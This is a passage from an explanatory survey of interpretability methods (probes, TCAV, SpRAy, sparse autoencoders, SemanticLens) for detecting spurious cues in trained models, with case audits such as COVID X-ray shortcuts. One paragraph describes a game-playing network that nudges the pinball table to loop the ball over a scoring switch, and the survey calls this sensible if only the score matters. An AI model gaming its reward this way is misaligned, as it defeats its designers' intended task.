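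Control tasks rest on the assumption that random labels have nothing to do with the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by running the same probes on activations from a model with random weights. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially, so the original accuracy had depended on the representation as well as the probe. Low selectivity therefore doesn't always mean a probe is too flexible.

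Like the model it examines, a probe can learn a shortcut. If one hospital tags most of its X-rays and another tags few, a probe for the tag may learn to recognise the hospital's scanner instead. A control probe trained on random labels would not reveal this. An engineer could instead train the control probe on tag labels shuffled among images from the same hospital. This keeps the link between hospital and label but breaks the link between each image and its own label.

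*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a control of this kind for probes that predicted success from a language model's internal states at various positions in a chain of reasoning. A probe could have scored well by detecting the position and predicting its usual success rate, so the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position. The real probes' AUC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

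A failed probe is less conclusive than a successful one. *Excess Separability* calls it weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that a linear classifier couldn't read the property at that layer. The model might encode the tag non-linearly or at a different layer.

### Feature-guided analysis

Feature-guided analysis replaces the linear classifier with short rules about individual units, or neurons. The engineer supplies the model, a choice of layers, and images labelled for whether a feature is present. The method builds a decision tree that compares one neuron's activation with a threshold at each branch. Each path that makes no mistakes on the training images becomes a rule, such as "if neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34, the feature is present." For each feature, the engineer keeps the rule that covers the most training images.

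Precision and recall measure how well a rule detects a feature in new images. Precision is the share of images satisfying the rule that have the feature, and recall is the share of images with the feature that satisfy the rule.

The method's developers tested it on a network that follows the centre line of a runway and another that detects objects for self-driving cars. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate the work in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. The runway data belonged to Boeing and the code was not public, so they rewrote the program and applied it to handwritten digits and microscope images of three types of lymphoma, a blood cancer.

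| Images | Study | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | Original | 76.65% | 61.88% | 3.5 |
| Driving scenes | Original | 74.25% | 32.13% | 18.1 |
| Handwritten digits | Replication | 99.63% | 60.30% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma tissue | Replication | 99.37% | 46.08% | 14.0 |

The high precision in the replication is probably due in part to an easier test. Its features were the networks' own labels or combinations of them, such as "digit 1" or "a digit with a circle in it", which the networks had learned to tell apart. For lymphoma, the researchers also kept only image patches that an existing network had classified with a score above 95%. The runway study included features like shadows and skid marks, which are more like spurious cues. The rule for detecting a shadow had 100% precision and 69.2% recall, but the rule for detecting an aircraft on the centre line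 had only 13.5% precision.

Recall depended heavily on the network, averaging 60.30%, 76.41% and 82.26% across three networks trained on digits, while precision stayed above 99.5%. Retraining a lymphoma network on different parts of the data changed recall by up to 22.63 percentage points. Low recall limits what an engineer can conclude from a rule. If a rule for the hospital tag had 46% recall, for example, more than half of the tagged images would not satisfy it.

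Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, raised recall by combining rules, so that a feature counts as present if an image satisfies any of them. In their illustration, 4,000 images have a feature. One rule finds 2,900 of them with 31 false alarms, and another finds the other 1,100 with 221 false alarms. Each rule is a path through a decision tree, and an image can follow only one path, so the recalls of 72.5% and 27.5% add up to 100%. The combined precision is 4,000 out of 4,252, or 94.1%.

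In their experiments, combining the ten rules with the widest coverage raised average recall from 59.55% to 85.31% for digits and from 53.86% to 84.68% for lymphoma. (The starting figures differ from the replication's because the setup was slightly different.) Precision fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. However, combining rules made them much longer. On the digit network, a single rule had about 20 conditions on average, while combinations built to cover 95% of the training images that showed the feature had about 780. Such a combination is too long to read as an explanation, but it could still help an engineer find images that contain the feature.

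### From encoded to used: concept vectors and TCAV

Rules and probes both show that a layer encodes the tag, but not that the diagnosis depends on it, as the two-number X-ray model illustrated. Belinkov describes studies in which probes recovered significant information even from random features, which had not been trained for any task.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) relates the encoded property to the model's output. The engineer collects images with and without the tag and, as with a probe, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept vector, which points from untagged toward tagged images in activation space.

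The engineer then takes images from the class of interest, such as "diseased", and computes for each one the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. Multiplying the gradient by the concept vector, number by number, and adding up the results gives the directional derivative. This is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move toward the concept. With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), it is

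0.5 × 0.6 + (−0.2) × 0.8 = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14.

The result is above zero, so a small step toward the tag would raise the score for "diseased", and the image counts as positive. TCAV reports the share of images that count as positive, which is 0.8 if 80 of 100 do.

This share doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a derivative of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.14. A concept vector fitted to meaningless groups of images can also produce a high share by chance. Engineers therefore fit more vectors to random sets of images and check that the real concept gives a clearly different result.

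Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that linear probes detect only whether a model encodes a concept, whereas TCAV also measures whether the model uses it. TCAV measures use correctly only if the concept vector represents the concept alone. Suppose the final layer computes 4*o* − 2, where *o* stands for signs of disease, so the tag has no effect. The gradient with respect to disease and the tag is then (4, 0) for every image. A clean vector for the tag would be (0, 1), which gives a derivative of zero. But if most of the tagged example images also show diseased lungs, the classifier may separate the two sets partly by disease and produce the vector (0.6, 0.8). The derivative is then 2.4 for every image, so TCAV gives the tag a score of 100% even though the model ignores it.

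An engineer can reduce this risk by choosing tagged and untagged examples with the same mix of diseased and healthy patients. That requires images from the minority groups, which are often scarce. The derivative also measures only the effect of a very small step, so it cannot show whether adding a whole tag would change a diagnosis.

### Intervention

In an intervention, the engineer adds the tag to images without it or removes it from images with it, runs the original and edited versions through the model, and counts the predictions that change. If the editing altered nothing else in the images, the tag caused those changes.

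It is worth testing both removing the cue and adding it. For example, a model might compute 3*o* + 3*t* − 2, where *t* is 1 for a tagged image and 0 otherwise, and predict "diseased" if the result is above zero. For a clearly diseased patient (*o* = 1) with a tag, the score is 4. Removing the tag lowers it to 1, so the prediction stays the same. For a healthy patient (*o* = 0) without a tag, the score is −2. Adding the tag raises it to 1, which changes the prediction to "diseased". An engineer who only removed tags from diseased patients' images would see no change in the predictions and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the tag.

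Editing an image can also change a model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the cue. A grey square over the tag is an unusual object, and the 2020 review mentions filling the gap with plausible content instead. Another safeguard is a comparable edit that doesn't involve the cue. If adding the tag to 200 healthy patients' images changes 120 predictions, and adding a blank patch of the same size in the same place changes 4, then covering that area can explain only a few of the 120 changes.

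Kauffmann and colleagues built a classifier for eight kinds of truck on the representations of CLIP, a general model trained to match images with captions. They suspected that CLIP relied on text in the images, so they inserted a logo into every test image. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. For classifiers built on two other general models, it fell by 0.3 percentage points with SimCLR and did not change with BarlowTwins. An ordinary supervised network lost 0.6 points. These small losses suggest that the logo did not hide much of the trucks. A fall in accuracy can understate how many predictions changed, because accuracy stays the same when one wrong label replaces another, and a newly correct prediction offsets a new error.

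The same study compared fish classifiers on the full test data and on a subset in which every image contained a person, with the classes rebalanced. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins. This is weaker evidence than the logo test, because photographs of fish with people may differ from other fish photographs in many ways besides the person.

Engineers can also intervene on activations, which helps when they cannot edit a cue cleanly in the input. They can add a multiple of the concept vector to a layer's activations, which pushes the representation toward "tagged" without changing the image. They can also copy some of the activations from the model's run on the tagged version of an image into its run on the untagged version. If copying the activations of only a few units changes the diagnosis, the engineer also learns where in the model the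 tag has its effect. Large changes can produce activations that never occur for real images, so it is useful to compare the result with that of a random change of the same size.

Kauffmann and colleagues also intervened on CLIP's activations by removing the feature maps in one early layer that responded most strongly to text. A feature map is the output of a single filter across the whole image. Accuracy on the images with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original images stayed about the same, at 85.2%. Together with the logo test, this result is good evidence that the text affected the predictions through those feature maps.

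An intervention that changes no predictions is harder to interpret. The model may not use the cue, or the edit may have left another copy of the same information in place. Covering the metal token in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, for example, would have left such a copy. Inside a model, too, a property may lie along several directions in activation space, and *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". If predictions stay the same after the removal, an engineer can train a new probe on the altered activations. If that probe still finds the tag, the model may still be using it.

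## Methods for searching a model for unsuspected cues

Probes, concept vectors and targeted edits all require engineers to name a cue first. To find a cue nobody suspects, they start from data they can compute without naming it, such as attribution maps, the model's errors or the activations of its units. A program sorts this data into groups or lists short enough to look through. A person still has to work out what the items in each one have in common and whether the model may legitimately use it for the task.

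### Clustering attribution maps with SpRAy

Reading thousands of attribution maps is slow, and an odd one is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps together.

The engineer first computes an LRP map for every image of one class, such as "horse", and shrinks the maps to the same small size. SpRAy then links each map to the maps most like it. Let W be the table of link strengths, and let D be a table with each map's total link strength on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Spectral clustering examines the eigenvalues, a set of characteristic numbers, of the matrix

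L = D − W.

L has one eigenvalue of zero for every group of maps that has no links to the rest. A group with a few weak links to the rest produces an eigenvalue slightly above zero. If the smallest eigenvalues are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the jump after the fourth suggests four groups. Engineers use this jump, called the eigengap, to decide which classes to examine more closely.

Because SpRAy compares maps and not photographs, two pictures that look different can fall in the same group if the model relied on the same area in both. SpRAy produced four groups for the older classifier that recognised horses by a source tag. In one, the relevance fell on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other signs of riding. The other two groups showed the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. SpRAy probably separated them because the tag sits in a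 different place in each format.

A person, not the program, names the groups. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, repeated the horse analysis to show how. They plotted the maps so that similar ones lay close together. The maps for "bird" formed one fairly even cloud, while those for "horse" had several small groups away from the main one. When they opened the images in one of these small groups, they saw a copyright notice at the bottom of each, and the maps showed that the relevance fell there. The other outlying groups had slightly different notices.

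A small separate group suggests that the model learned a special strategy for a few images. That strategy may be good, since a network can recognise some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails. If it looks wrong, the engineer can test the suspected cue by intervention. Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

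Anders and colleagues also tested whether the clusters reveal a planted cue. For each of ten pairs of image classes, they trained one network on clean images and another on images in which half of one class had a two-by-two-pixel grey box in the corner. The networks trained with the box were consistently less accurate when it appeared on the other class in the test images, so they had learned to use it. The researchers expected SpRAy's clusters to be easier to separate for these networks. The clusters were considerably easier to separate for some pairs, but the difference was less consistent than the loss of accuracy. An engineer who relied only on how separable the clusters were would have missed the box in some pairs.

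SpRAy is most useful when a model uses a cue on some images of a class and not on others. If the cue contributes to nearly every prediction, the maps look alike and no odd group appears. In almost all boat photographs, for example, the older classifier identified the boat by the water at the bottom of the image. Someone has to look at the main group as well as the outliers to notice such a cue. Shrinking the maps can erase a small cue, and a cue that moves around the image may spread over many groups. SpRAy also works poorly on very small groups of images, and it shares the weaknesses of the attribution method, including its difficulty with cues that have no particular location.

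### Explaining similarity with BiLRP

SpRAy explains predictions, so it needs a model that makes them, but general models such as PubMedCLIP often supply only representations. BiLRP extends LRP to such models by explaining why they represent two inputs as similar, and it needs no labels.

Let φ_m(x) be the *m*-th number in the representation of image *x*. A common measure of similarity multiplies the two representations number by number and adds up the results:

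s(x, x′) = Σ_m φ_m(x) · φ_m(x′).

BiLRP runs LRP separately for each of these numbers, once on each image. It then gives a score to every pair of parts, with part *i* from the first image and part *i′* from the second:

R(i, i′) = Σ_m LRP_i(φ_m, x) · LRP_i′(φ_m, x′).

A pair scores highly if both parts contributed strongly to the same numbers in the representation. If each LRP map adds up to the number it explains, the scores of all pairs add up to the similarity.

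Suppose each X-ray has two parts, the lungs and a corner with writing, and the representation has two numbers. The first image has the representation (1, 3) and the second has (2, 3), so their similarity is 1 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 11. In both images, the first number comes entirely from the lungs. The second number comes from the lungs and the corner in the first image, which contribute 1 and 2, and entirely from the corner in the second image. Multiplying the contributions gives these scores:

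| | Lungs of second image | Corner of second image |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs of first image | 2 | 3 |
| Corner of first image | 0 | 6 |

The two corners account for 6 of the 11 points, so the model treats these patients as similar mostly because both scans have writing on them. Kauffmann and colleagues used this method to discover PubMedCLIP's reliance on writing.

Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have 50,176 pixels each, which gives more than 2.5 billion pairs of pixels to score. Engineers therefore add up the scores over larger patches. Dividing each image into a grid of seven by seven patches leaves 2,401 pairs, and engineers can draw the strongest of these as lines between the two images.

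The engineer also has to choose which images to compare, because 10,000 images form almost 50 million pairs. One option is to start with pairs that the model represents as very similar but an expert would not consider similar. A cue can stay hidden if it matters only in pairs that nobody chose. Whoever reviews the result must judge whether the matching parts should make the images similar, which depends on how developers will use the representation. A high score for two patches of writing also doesn't show that a later classifier will use writing, since it may give that part of the representation little or no weight.

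### Searching for groups of errors

In slice discovery, an engineer runs the model on labelled test images and looks for a slice, a coherent subset on which the model makes similar errors. The methods differ mainly in how they group the images.

Spotlight searches the model's own representation, usually that of the last layer before the output. It places a centre somewhere in activation space and gives each image a weight *w*, which is largest at the centre and falls to zero with distance. It then moves the centre and changes the width of the region to maximise the average loss,

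Σ_i w_i ℓ_i / Σ_i w_i,

where ℓ_i is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on image *i*. The total weight must stay above a minimum that the engineer sets, because otherwise the region would shrink to the single worst image. After finding one region, Spotlight reduces the losses there and searches for the next.

Domino represents the images with a separate model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. It groups the images into slices by their position in that space, their true labels and the predictions of the model under test. Because text shares this space, Domino can describe a slice using phrases that lie close to it.

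Influence embeddings group errors by their source in the training data. The influence of a training image on a test image is an estimate of how the test image's loss would change if the training image were given more weight in training. The method summarises these influences as a list of numbers for each test image, then clusters the lists. Errors in the same cluster tend to be influenced by the same training images, so the engineer can look for the fault there.

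Singla and colleagues used features from a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because people tend to find such features easier to recognise in images. They then used a decision tree to find feature values that go with a high error rate, such as a high value on one feature and a low value on another. To name each feature, an engineer looks at the images in which it is strongest.

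The choice of representation can decide whether a search succeeds. The model in the worked example relies only on the tag and gets 500 of 10,000 test images wrong. If its last layer encodes only the tag, the 250 diseased patients without a tag have the same representation as the 4,750 healthy patients without one. Spotlight then finds nothing unusual, because the error rate is 5% in both the untagged region (250 of 5,000) and the tagged region. If the layer also encodes disease, even though the model doesn't use it, the 250 patients form a separate region where the model is always wrong. A method that uses another model's representation, as Domino does, can separate these patients in either case, provided the other model can recognise the disease.

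Slice discovery can find a spurious cue only if the test set includes labelled examples where the cue points to the wrong class, whatever representation the method uses. When the tag matches every diagnosis, the tag-only model makes no errors, so there is no slice to discover. The same applies to a cue that misleads the model only when it appears on the wrong class, if the test set has no such images. Slice discovery can save engineers from having to guess which minority groups to check, but only if those groups are in the data.

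A slice can also have many errors even if the model isn't relying on a wrong cue. In the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, high error rates sometimes came from faint signs or wrong labels, so someone has to look at the images to find the cause. A high error rate can also arise by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of 10,000 images, and someone divides the images at random into 500 groups of 20. About eight groups would contain at least four errors, an error rate of 20% or more. A program that searches for the worst groups will tend to find such groups, so engineers should measure the error rate again on new images that share the suspected property.

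### Labelling neurons with SemanticLens

Another approach is to list everything that a model's units respond to, whether or not it has caused an error. SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues developed, does this for whole layers. It collects the images that activate each neuron most strongly and crops them to the part that mattered. A second model such as CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, its embedding. The average embedding represents the neuron:

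e_k = (1/n) Σ_x F(x),

where *n* is the number of crops for neuron *k*, *x* runs over those crops and F is the second model. The researchers used 30 crops per neuron for ImageNet photographs and 20 for skin images.

CLIP can also embed text, so an engineer can type "watermark" and find the neurons with the closest embeddings. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

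which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. SemanticLens subtracts the similarity to an empty text, e_0, as a baseline. To audit a model, the engineer writes one list of valid concepts for the task and another of spurious ones. Each neuron then gets two scores:

valid_k = max over valid concepts *v* of [cos(e_v, e_k) − cos(e_0, e_k)]

spurious_k = max over spurious concepts *s* of [cos(e_s, e_k) − cos(e_0, e_k)].

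Suppose a neuron in a skin-cancer model has a similarity of 0.30 to "ruler", its best match on the spurious list, and 0.21 to its best match on the valid list. Subtracting its similarity to the empty text, 0.24, gives a spurious score of 0.06 and a valid score of −0.03, so the neuron counts as spurious. If both scores are below zero, the neuron matches nothing on either list and counts as unexpected. An extension of LRP adds a relevance score, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to predictions of a given class. A person can then inspect the neurons that are both relevant and unexpected first.

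Dreyer and colleagues looked at such neurons in a ResNet-50 network trained to recognise oxen, among other things. Three of them responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which appear with oxen in many of the training photographs. The researchers added these to the spurious list and tested some of them with generated pictures that contained no ox. When the pictures showed only a palm tree, an Indian person or a cart, the network's "ox" scores still separated them quite easily from real ox photographs, with an AUC above 0.98. When the pictures combined all three, the AUC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half of them, so testing each cue separately would have understated the problem.

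They then audited 26 ImageNet classes and found that the network used spurious or background features for all of them, such as snow for "shovel". But the lists of valid concepts were fairly short, so a legitimate neuron can fail to match because nobody listed its concept. The audit therefore supports the claim that such cues are common more strongly than the claim that every unmatched neuron is a fault.

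#### The melanoma audit

The most detailed test examined a VGG-16, a standard image network, trained on a public collection of skin images to distinguish the skin cancer melanoma from other skin conditions. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, ragged borders, varied colours, large diameter and changes over time, and the researchers based their list of valid concepts on these signs. Their list of spurious concepts included hair, rulers, skin markings, plasters and reddened skin, several of which earlier studies had reported as problems. They embedded the neurons with a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

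The network had learned several medically sensible concepts, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion and irregular streaks. It also had neurons for rulers, blue plasters and red skin. According to the relevance scores, red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the answer "other", while rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The test set contained no melanoma images with reddened skin or plasters, so a model that treated either as a sign of a harmless condition would have lost no accuracy, and slice discovery would have had no resulting errors to analyze.

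The researchers tried two repairs. In the first, they removed 40 neurons that they had labelled as spurious from the 512 in the layer before the output. In the second, they removed training images that contained the artefacts and retrained the network, adding artificial artefacts to images at random so that artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. Both repairs improved accuracy on test images without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

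The researchers then inserted artefacts into clean test images to see whether the networks still used the cues. They copied rulers and plasters from other images and imitated reddened skin with a transparent red layer. Removing the 40 neurons had made only a slight difference. With the red layer, the pruned network's accuracy on images without melanoma still fell by more than 20%. Retraining greatly reduced sensitivity to all three artefacts. The audit had therefore found real weaknesses, but the cues could still affect the diagnosis without the neurons it had labelled.

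If the network had treated red skin as evidence for "other", adding the red layer should have helped on images without melanoma, but it did not. The layer covered the lesion as well as the skin around it, so it may have changed more than the suspected cue.

#### Dependence on a second model

SemanticLens relies on its second model to recognise what a neuron's images have in common. To check this for ordinary photographs, the researchers showed people three sets of images, two of which came from the same neuron, and asked them to find the odd one out. People chose correctly in 85.6% of cases, although they were paid online workers who may have hurried, and the embeddings gave the right answer in over 97%. This is good evidence that the embeddings can tell ordinary concepts apart, but little evidence about rare medical ones. CLIP's weaknesses, such as its reaction to logos, could also affect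 the labels it gives to another model's neurons.

Some neurons respond to several different things. Averaging the embeddings of their images gives a point between the concepts, which may match none of them well. Dreyer and colleagues found many such neurons in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and fewer in larger and more accurate networks. The method can also miss a cue that activates a neuron only weakly, since it uses only the images with the strongest activations.

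### Sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. For example, activations of 0.5 and 0 stand for "dog", and 1 and 0.5 stand for "apple". Neither neuron has a meaning by itself, so labelling them one at a time would fail.

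A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the list of activations *a* from one layer, rewrites it as a much longer list of features *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original:

f = ReLU(W_1 a + b_1)

â = W_2 f + b_2.

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive value. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants *b* to minimise

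‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The columns of W_2 usually have a fixed length, because the network could otherwise shrink the features and enlarge the weights to compensate. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, as a concept vector does, but researchers don't have to name the concept beforehand.

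To label the features, engineers usually collect the texts or images that activate each one and ask a language model to describe what those examples have in common. A second language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new examples. If the predictions are accurate, the feature receives a high interpretability score. To find unsuspected cues, an engineer can rank the features by their contribution to a class and read the labels for anything that should not affect the classification.

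This check begins with examples where the feature is active, so it gives little information about similar examples where the feature stays inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for these directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and asked a language model to write ten similar texts, without giving the model a label for the feature. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

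They applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested scored well. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Readers who didn't know where the texts came from judged 79% of a sample of the failed texts to be indistinguishable from the original examples, against 83% of texts that did activate the feature, so poorly generated texts don't explain the low scores.

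The proportion of insensitive features, about 6%, may not hold for the whole autoencoder, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or that stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They also found that average sensitivity declined with width across seven types of autoencoder. Wider autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, so engineers who choose one for its accuracy may get features that miss more of what their labels describe.

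Feature absorption is one known reason that a feature can stay inactive on inputs that fit its label. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. It could represent a text on algebra with both, but the training penalty favors using only the algebra feature, so the mathematics feature stays inactive. In a model for X-rays, a general feature for hospital tags might likewise stay inactive on the tags of one large hospital that has its own feature. An engineer who removed the general feature and saw no change in the predictions for that hospital's X-rays could wrongly conclude that the tags don't affect them.

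The labels also introduce errors. In early trials, Tian and colleagues gave the language model an automatic description of the feature along with the example texts. The new texts then activated the feature less often, which they attribute to descriptions that were too general or imprecise. They also found that some features with low interpretability scores seemed understandable when they read the examples themselves.

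It is also unclear how much a particular set of features reflects the model. An autoencoder is a separately trained approximation. Its training starts from random weights, so a second autoencoder trained on the same activations can divide them into different features. A suspicious feature is more convincing if it reappears in a second autoencoder and changing it changes the model's predictions. The list of features can still omit a cue, because it covers only what the autoencoder reconstructed.

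### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire challenged the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, arguing in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models are understandable as they are. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. The audit examined "neuron poles", apparently treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

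Cammarata co-wrote a 2020 paper describing a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts, a view he helped establish but now rejects. He says cats' faces and the fronts of cars share a V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

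He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". On this account the meanings are connected, but a person may need to know the neuron's history to see how. If he is right, engineers could audit neurons directly, as SemanticLens does, and rely less on a second network's approximation.

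The headline figures exaggerate the progress. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he has now examined a random sample of 500 of them with modern AI tools and thinks that about 70% have one main meaning. It is fairer to compare the 1.7% with this figure than with the headline 90%, which comes from a different model, as thezvi also points out. The 70% depends much more on what counts as one meaning than on sampling error, which is only about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons.

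Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His objection matters for debugging because a spurious cue could be one of the small secondary responses that the definition allows. A neuron that mainly detects printed text might also respond to one hospital's tag, and an auditor who recorded only its main function would list it as harmless.

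Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and when these reports appeared he had not yet published the accompanying technical paper. Outside researchers will need the paper's methods to check the 90% figure. Nanda's other worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, would remain even if the figure held up. Engineers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, and neurons can have combined effects that their separate labels don't reveal. Partial understanding can be enough to find a spurious cue, as it was in the melanoma audit, but not to show that a model has no others.

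## Audits of trained image, audio and medical models

The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag is a well-known early case of good test scores hiding a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it when they examined two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. One model used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches of an image, and the other was a deep network. Both were among the most accurate of their time on categories such as horses, cars and trains.

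For some horse photographs, the deep network's relevance map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Nobody had previously noticed the tags, probably because people rarely look through a whole benchmark. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, while the deep network's output hardly changed. The tag can't explain the Fisher vector model's whole score, since most of the horse photographs had no tag.

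The same study audited a network that played the video game Pinball better than people do. Late in training, its relevance maps stopped highlighting the flippers and mainly highlighted a few high-scoring switches. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would end the turn after a few strong shakes. Nudging is a sensible strategy if only the game's score matters, so whether it counts as a fault depends on the task. In another game, Breakout, the maps showed the network learning to dig tunnels at the corners of the playing field, as skilled human players do.

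Most of the cues found in later audits are marks of the data's source, traces of the recording device, objects or people that appear with the target, or artefacts of preprocessing. The kind of cue helps engineers predict when a model will fail. A source mark may stop predicting the target when the model is used at another hospital, a device trace when the scanner is replaced, and a preprocessing artefact when the software is updated. Objects and people may continue to appear with the target in most images, in which case the errors are concentrated in the minority of images that break the pattern.

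### Marks of the data's source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that deep networks could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. Images of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this type to find out what they had learned. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. The detectors did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Detectors trained on the Spanish images likewise lost performance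 on images from the first sources, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region and research team.

The researchers checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler models generalised no better. The Spanish collection also counted patients as positive based on laboratory tests, so some of their X-rays might have shown no sign of the disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

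They looked for the cues with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that compares each image with many others instead of a single neutral one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the shoulders, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The network changed how opaque the lungs appeared, as the disease would, but it also added or removed the side markers and altered the edges.

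Next they edited the images. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. These results come from individual images, so they show that the cues could strongly affect a prediction but not how often they did.

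Even a good score at a new hospital would not have shown that the detectors relied on real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex in both datasets, and either feature could correlate with COVID-19 in both. They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they inferred the share from the size of the drop in performance rather than measuring it directly.

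Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar cue in PubMedCLIP, the general medical model that represented scans as similar when both had writing on them. They used the same two sources but also included negative images from the online collection that supplied the positives, which made the fault visible in the test results. The balanced accuracy of the classifier built on PubMedCLIP fell from 88.6% overall to 75.2% on the online collection alone, and its false-alarm rate rose from 14% to 40%. A test set with only NIH negatives would have shown no false alarms.

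The 40% false-alarm rate is imprecise because the test set had only 25 negative images from the online collection. Ten false alarms among 25 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 59%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the NIH images, which had no false alarms among 45.

These numbers come from the 2024 preprint. BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin, reports in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that the journal Nature Machine Intelligence has since published the study. The journal version is the better source for exact figures, which may differ from the preprint's. BIFOLD also explains that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on writing from CLIP, the model its developers adapted. Other models built on CLIP may have inherited the same weakness.

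### The recording device and its surroundings

A cue can also vary within a single hospital system. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Before training any model to detect fractures, they ran the images through a network trained on everyday photographs and recorded 2,048 activations for each one. The activations clustered mainly by the scanner that had taken the image.

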